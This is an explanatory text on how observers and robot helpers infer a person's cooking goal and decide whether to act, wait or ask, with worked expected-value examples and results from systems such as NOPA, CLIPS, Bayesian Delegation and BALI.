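People's judgements in the maze also varied. When Ying and colleagues split the participants in half, the correlation between the two halves' average judgements was between 0.73 and 0.80, so LIRAS agreed with people about as well as the two halves agreed with each other.

LIRAS still depends on simple scenes and full instructions. It reads pictures one grid square at a time, and someone must list the possible actions and state rules that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. In these tests, the situation also supplied the candidate goals, such as four gems. Ying and colleagues tried to compare LIRAS with AutoToM, the similar system mentioned earlier. AutoToM accepts only text, so they had Gemini and GPT-4o describe the pictures, but the descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that the comparison failed.

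## Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

A friend often wants to know a cook's goal in order to help, but has to choose how to help while still unsure of it. In the earlier example with the pot and the carrot, the observer ended with probabilities of 0.64 for soup, 0.33 for pasta and 0.03 for tea. A simple policy would be to assume that the cook is making soup and drop a stock cube in the water.

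Suppose the right help saves the cook three minutes and the wrong help costs four, because the cook has to empty the pot and refill it. Helping with soup at once then gains, on average:

0.64 × 3 − 0.36 × 4 ≈ 0.5 minutes

If asking takes half a minute and the cook answers clearly, it gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 minutes. So the friend should ask, even though soup is about twice as likely as pasta.

The friend could also get out the colander, which would save two minutes if the cook is making pasta and otherwise waste only a tenth of a minute, since the cook can ignore it. Chopping an onion would save a minute if the cook is making soup or pasta and waste a minute if the cook is making tea. Or the friend could wait to see whether the cook adds a stock cube or opens the pasta. Waiting would improve the friend's guess, but suppose that by then the right help would save only two minutes.

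| What the friend does | Average gain in minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Adds the stock cube | 0.5 |
| Gets out the colander | 0.6 |
| Chops an onion | 0.9 |
| Waits for the next action, then helps with the likelier dish | 1.1 |
| Asks, then helps | 2.5 |

The colander beats the stock cube although pasta is the less likely dish, because an unwanted colander does almost no harm.

With the original figures, adding the stock cube is better than doing nothing if the probability of soup is above 57 percent, but it is better than asking only if that probability is above 93 percent. If a mistake wasted 20 minutes, the friend would need to be more than 87 percent sure of soup for adding the cube to be better than doing nothing. If the friend misunderstands one answer in ten, the average gain from asking falls from 2.5 minutes to 1.8.

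### Help that suits several goals

Chopping the onion is a good choice because soup and pasta both use it. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a simulated home helper that looks for steps like this. A neural network trained on simulated chores proposes goals, and the helper filters them by inverse planning. It then scores each subgoal that appears in the remaining hypotheses:

value = (share of hypotheses with the subgoal × steps saved) − helper's effort − disruption to the room

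The researchers also set a weight for each of the three parts. Suppose 19 of 20 hypotheses include boiling water, and the helper would save the cook three steps by doing it. The first part of the score is then 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. Chopping celery would save four steps but appears in only 12 hypotheses, so the first part of its score is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

In one of Puig and colleagues' examples, the helper sees someone pick up two forks and infers that they are setting places for two, but can't tell whether they will use the dining table or the coffee table. It hands the person two plates instead of guessing where to put them. If the helper picks up an object that turns out to be unnecessary, the last part of the formula encourages it to put the object back. Puig and colleagues report that NOPA outperformed every method they compared it with in tests with simulated people and human players. *MindZero*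 (2026) still used NOPA's planner to choose what help to give.

The formula has no separate penalty for damage, though. It counts stock in the pasta water only as a change to the room, much like a plate on the wrong table. That may be enough for setting tables, where people can undo most mistakes, but a helper that cooks would need to distinguish damage from changes that are easy to undo.

A more cautious helper could ignore the person's goal and try to keep as many goals as possible within reach, for example by washing pans. Puig and colleagues argue that such help would often be counterproductive in real homes. A helper that keeps the counter clear for any dish might put away the flour the cook has just measured.

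*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that uses the whole posterior over goals. For each action the helper could take, CLIPS estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal and averages these costs, weighted by the goals' probabilities. It then takes the action with the lowest average. This is the calculation in the table above, with costs in place of gains.

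However, CLIPS doesn't account for the benefit of asking which goal is right, because it calculates each cost as if the person and the helper would both follow the best plan for that goal. It would choose sensibly between the colander and the stock cube, but it would never rate asking "soup or pasta?" as better than either.

### Cooks who infer each other's subtasks

Two people who have agreed to make a salad know the goal, but each still has to guess what the other will do next. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, studied this with simulated cooks in small kitchens based on *Overcooked*. The cooks know the recipe but can't talk. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, has each cook keep a probability for every way of dividing up the work. With two cooks and two subtasks, chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, there are four possibilities:

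- the first cook chops the tomato and the second the lettuce
- the first chops the lettuce and the second the tomato
- both work on the tomato
- both work on the lettuce

The cooks sometimes have to work on the same subtask. In one kitchen, a counter separates them, so one has to pass the tomato across for the other to chop. Each cook starts with a prior that favours divisions of work they could finish quickly. After every move, each cook uses inverse planning to update the probability of each division, assumes the most probable one is correct and plans its next move to fit.

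Wu and colleagues (2021) compared this method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Each run stopped after 100 steps if the cooks hadn't finished.

| How every cook in the team decides | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Subtasks finished, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Same prior, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
| All divisions equally likely at first, then updated | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
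| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |
| Does its own quickest subtask and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |

With two cooks, most of the improvement came from the prior and from being able to share a subtask. Updating saved only about two steps, which is within the uncertainty of the averages. Updating helped more with three cooks, probably because there were more ways to get in each other's way. Cooks who didn't update also got stuck when two of them were holding things that had to go on the same plate and neither would put theirs down.

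In the 2020 preprint of *Too many cooks*, a cook using Bayesian Delegation needed 58.9 steps with a partner that ignored everyone else, while two cooks that both ignored each other needed 71.1. Averaged over all partners, the Bayesian Delegation cook needed 48.3 steps and the version that started with every division of the work equally likely needed 48.8, a difference too small to favour either.

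Wu, Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch pairs of simulated cooks and judge who was doing what. Their average judgements correlated with the model's at 0.73, and at 0.64 when the model didn't update. Coordination was hardest for the simulated cooks in the open kitchen, because a cook who moved down might be fetching a plate, going round the other cook or getting out of the way.

Acting on the most probable division works here because mistakes are easy to undo. A cook who picks up the wrong vegetable can put it down a step later. The same policy would be riskier for a cook about to add salt, which can't be taken back out.

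### Inferring a goal from words and actions

What a real cook says is evidence about their goal, even when they don't name the dish. Suppose someone making pasta would ask for the colander one time in five, and someone making soup or tea would ask one time in a hundred. Hearing "Can you pass me the colander?" would then raise the probability of pasta from 0.33 to about 0.91.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, added a term for words to inverse planning:

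P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan for the goal) × P(actions | plan for the goal)

In their maze, a person and a robot work together to reach one of four gems. For each gem, the model makes a joint plan and selects the steps the person would want the robot to do, such as unlocking a door. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely the person would be to express those steps in the words they used.

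In one maze, the person says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" According to both viewers and the model, this made the green gem less likely to be the goal, because the person could reach it without help. It also made the red gem less likely, because that gem was closer to a different door. Similarly, a cook who asks for the sugar probably can't reach it.

The researchers showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The table gives the average probability for the correct gem, which would be 0.25 for someone guessing.

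| Observer | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction made the most difference at the start, when a helper can save the most work. Observers could rarely identify the goal from the instruction alone and relied on later actions to do so. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97 when both had the instructions and 0.93 when neither did.

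These observers only watched, but CLIPS uses a similar model to choose what the robot does. It also considers the person's likely goal when interpreting instructions. If someone puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", they probably want three of each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave better help than a system that followed instructions literally, inverse planning from actions alone, and GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images.

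A helper also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose a robot stands still while it works out what the cook wants. An observer might reasonably infer that the cook doesn't need help, since otherwise the robot would be doing something. If the robot makes the same inference, it will go on standing there. CLIPS avoids this problem by updating its probabilities only on what the person does and says.

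### When to ask

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose et al., 2025) introduces BALI, a method for robots that help people cook. The person says roughly what they want, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts work. A language model proposes dishes that fit the person's words and actions, so the robot doesn't need a list of recipes in advance. The model scores the dishes and revises its proposals after each step.

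The robot measures its uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when one dish is certain and highest when all the dishes are equally likely:

H = −Σ P(g) log P(g)

The robot asks a question when its uncertainty, H, is greater than C × log n, where n is the number of dishes and C represents how disruptive an interruption would be. H can be at most log n, so C is the share of the maximum uncertainty that H must exceed before the robot asks. C is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which makes the robot less likely to ask several questions in a row.

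With our probabilities for soup, pasta and tea, H is 0.76 and log 3 is 1.10, so the robot would ask once C was below 0.69. If C fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over ten steps, the robot would ask on the sixth step after its last question.

This rule depends on how uncertain the goal is, but not on how bad a mistake would be. Soup and stock both need peeled carrots, so a robot that doesn't know which one someone is making could peel the carrots anyway, but the rule may make it ask first. If the robot is 95 percent sure that a dish should contain peanuts, H is only 29 percent of its maximum, so the robot may add them without asking, even if someone is allergic.

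To choose a question, the robot estimates how much each one would reduce H. "Warm or chilled?" helps distinguish oatmeal from a parfait but not soup from pasta. For simplicity, BALI treats every answer as equally likely, so it overrates questions about unlikely dishes. With our probabilities, "Is it tea?" would reduce H by about 0.13 on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Treating "yes" and "no" as equally likely would give an estimate of 0.44.

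### Testing the questions

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulations in which a cook made one of 30 recipes without telling the robot which. They counted any steps beyond those the recipe needed as mistakes.

| Method | First choice correct | Correct dish in top three | Mistakes per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Cook's actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
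| GOOD, which uses only dialogue | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI's first choice was correct only slightly more often than GOOD's, but BALI made about a third as many mistakes. One likely reason is that BALI scores each action by how well it fits all the candidate dishes, so it can help before identifying the right one. BALI also looks several steps ahead and filters out unsuitable actions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three features.

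The robot asked about two questions per meal. With the small model, these questions raised accuracy a lot but prevented less than one mistake per meal. If each question takes half a minute, asking saves time only when a mistake wastes more than about 1.2 minutes.

The paper's timing figures don't fit its accuracy figures. When the robot asked questions, its last wrong guess reportedly came, on average, 6 to 7 percent of the way through the meal. Accuracy is the share of steps at which the robot's guess is correct, so it should have been at least 93 percent, but the reported figure is 75 to 79 percent. The figures for the other versions of BALI are consistent. In one that knew all the recipes and many ways of making each, the last wrong guess came at 9.3 percent and accuracy was 95 percent. Until someone explains the discrepancy, BALI's accuracy and mistakes are a safer basis for judging it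 than the claim that it settles on the right dish almost immediately.

Oddly, when the researchers gave BALI only the list of 30 recipes, its accuracy with questions was 64 percent, lower than the 75 percent without the list, although it made fewer mistakes. Perhaps guessing correctly was easier when the robot could describe the dish in its own words.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they took turns with the robot. The researchers ran only three trials with real people, all from their own research group. The robot computed for 12 to 14 seconds at each step, so two of its pauses together lasted about as long as our half-minute question.

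### What a question costs

*PACT* (2026) proposes a different way to score robots that ask questions:

score = steps with correct help / (steps + questions)

A robot that adds the stock cube at once has an expected score of 0.64, because the probability that the person is making soup is 0.64. One that asks first and then helps correctly scores 0.5. Acting at once is therefore better by this measure, while asking is much better by our estimate in minutes. In effect, PACT lowers the score as much for a question as for an extra step without help, and treats wrong help as no worse than none. PACT is convenient for comparing robots, but someone who has to empty a pot after wrong help might prefer to count minutes.

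A question's timing also affects how disruptive it is. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues, who interrupted people working on a computer either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Interruptions in the middle made people slower, more anxious and more likely to make errors. A robot should therefore probably wait until the cook finishes chopping before asking about the sauce.

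But if it waits too long to ask, the cook may have to remember what they were doing and why. *EgoAsk* (2026) studies this trade-off for robots that learn about people's belongings. It compares asking questions during a task, asking them afterwards, and letting the person decide what to explain, and predicts that questions during the task will be more disruptive.

A question may also be informative but hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) argue in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that robots should account for this, since hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers and then to more questions. Their robot asks about visible features such as colour and shape. "The red one?" is easier to answer than "The one with more salt?", even if both would identify the jar.

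### Moving to see more

A helper can often learn more without asking by moving to a better position. In *active goal recognition*, the observer infers the person's goal and also chooses where to look. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who can place one monitor on a map. It is better to put the monitor on only one of the routes than where the routes to both goals overlap. The overlap would almost guarantee a sighting, but the sighting wouldn't show which goal the person wanted. If the monitor is on only one route and the person doesn't appear there, that is evidence for the other goal.

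In the kitchen, watching the pasta shelf might help the friend tell soup from pasta, while watching the tap won't. Suppose someone making pasta has an 80 percent chance of going to the shelf in the next minute, and someone making soup or tea has a 10 percent chance. If the friend watches the shelf for that minute and the cook doesn't go to it, the friend's probability for soup should rise from 0.64 to 0.86.

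Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people walking to one of three places on a grid. An observer succeeded if it ended up giving the true goal a probability above one half. The table shows the easiest and hardest settings:

| Observer | Small grid, person starts nearby | Large grid, person starts far away |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, learns only from sightings | 24% | 12% |
| Searches for the person and follows, learns only from sightings | 66% | 16% |
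| Heads for the person's likeliest position, also learns from not seeing them | 82% | 60% |
| Plans ahead for informative views, also learns from not seeing them | 82% | 30% |

When Zhang and colleagues gave both ways of inferring goals the same sequence of views, the one that learned from empty views did better in every setting. Planning ahead helped less, because the program could look only about four steps ahead on the large grid. It did better there when it went to where the person probably was.

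The simulated people didn't know they were being watched and never reacted. In a small kitchen, a robot that keeps moving to get a better view would soon block the fridge.

### Making a goal plain

The person acting can also help the observer by choosing *legible* actions, which make the goal clear to someone watching. A cook making pasta with carrots could start with either ingredient. In the earlier example, cutting the carrot after filling the pot left the probability of pasta at 0.33, whereas opening the pasta would have raised it to 0.88. A cook who wants help should open the pasta first, even if the carrots take longer.

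The easiest way to do something isn't always the way that makes your goal clearest to others. A cook might hold up the colander on the way to the sink to show the friend what they are about to do, even though this doesn't help prepare the pasta.

Helpers should also make their own intentions clear. If the friend says "I'll add a stock cube" and reaches for it slowly, a cook making pasta can object before the cube goes in. Suppose a mistake then wastes half a minute instead of four. The average gain from helping with soup rises from 0.5 minutes to 1.7, without the friend having to ask anything. The 2020 preprint of *Too many cooks* describes it as a risk that its method has no way to resolve conflicts by communicating. Its cooks are silent, so they could not have given such a warning.

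### When help is unwelcome

A helper can know a person's goal and still hinder them. In one of BALI's real trials, the robot correctly guessed that the person wanted something with fruit, but it started blending before all the ingredients were there. In another, it worked out that the person was making a salad and then poured oil into the bowl, which the person marked as a mistake. Better goal recognition wouldn't have prevented either error. Two trials can't show how common such errors are, but they show that a helper can know what dish someone is making without knowing what the person wants done next or who should do it.

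A helper may also be unsure whether the person wants help, since some people enjoy tasks like chopping carrots. BALI's tests assumed that either partner could do any step, and NOPA's formula rewards saving the person effort. If the cook would rather work alone one time in five, and unwanted help is as bad as losing four minutes, then help with a known goal gains an average of 1.6 minutes instead of three. A question such as "Do you want a hand?" is about whether the cook wants help, and may have nothing to do with which dish the cook is making.

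Help can also change the goal. In an example from the BALI paper, someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils some water. The robot infers that pasta is more likely than rice and fetches it. When the person puts the pasta in the pot, the robot raises its estimate that they wanted pasta. But someone who had been thinking of risotto might also use the pasta, because it is already on the counter and sending it back seems rude. The robot should therefore treat the person's use of the pasta as weaker evidence than if they had fetched it themselves.

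A robot that ignores its own influence on people's choices could gradually narrow what a household eats. Each time someone accepts pasta it has fetched, the robot raises its prior for pasta and becomes more likely to fetch it again. Its measured accuracy would also rise if researchers compared its guesses with what people ended up making. BALI's experiments couldn't detect this effect because the simulated cooks had fixed recipes. In a better test, people would write down what they want before the robot acts, and researchers would compare those answers with what people cook with and without its help.

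Influencing the cook can help if it leaves the choice open. Putting out both the pasta and the stock cubes saves time for either dish, and the cook's choice then reveals the goal. Ghose and colleagues compared BALI with an earlier method that steers towards moments when people with different goals would act differently. With a known list of recipes, the earlier method made 2.1 mistakes per meal using only the cook's actions, compared with 6.2 for a language model that was also given the cook's preferences.

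Recognizing goals better usually requires collecting more information about the household. BALI's real trials used an overhead camera and a microphone, and an active observer would also move to wherever it could see the most. A good prior requires a record of past meals, which could reveal an illness, a religious fast or an overnight guest. The *Too many cooks* preprint mentions surveillance and law enforcement as possible uses of systems like its own.

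Asking someone about their goal can reduce the need to watch them. A robot that asks "Soup or pasta?" can learn what to help with tonight without a camera on the pasta shelf, and it can delete the answer after dinner. It would then have a worse prior tomorrow and need to ask more questions. Some households might accept that in exchange for more privacy, but experiments with simulated cooks and people on a grid can't show how many would, because neither has any privacy at stake.
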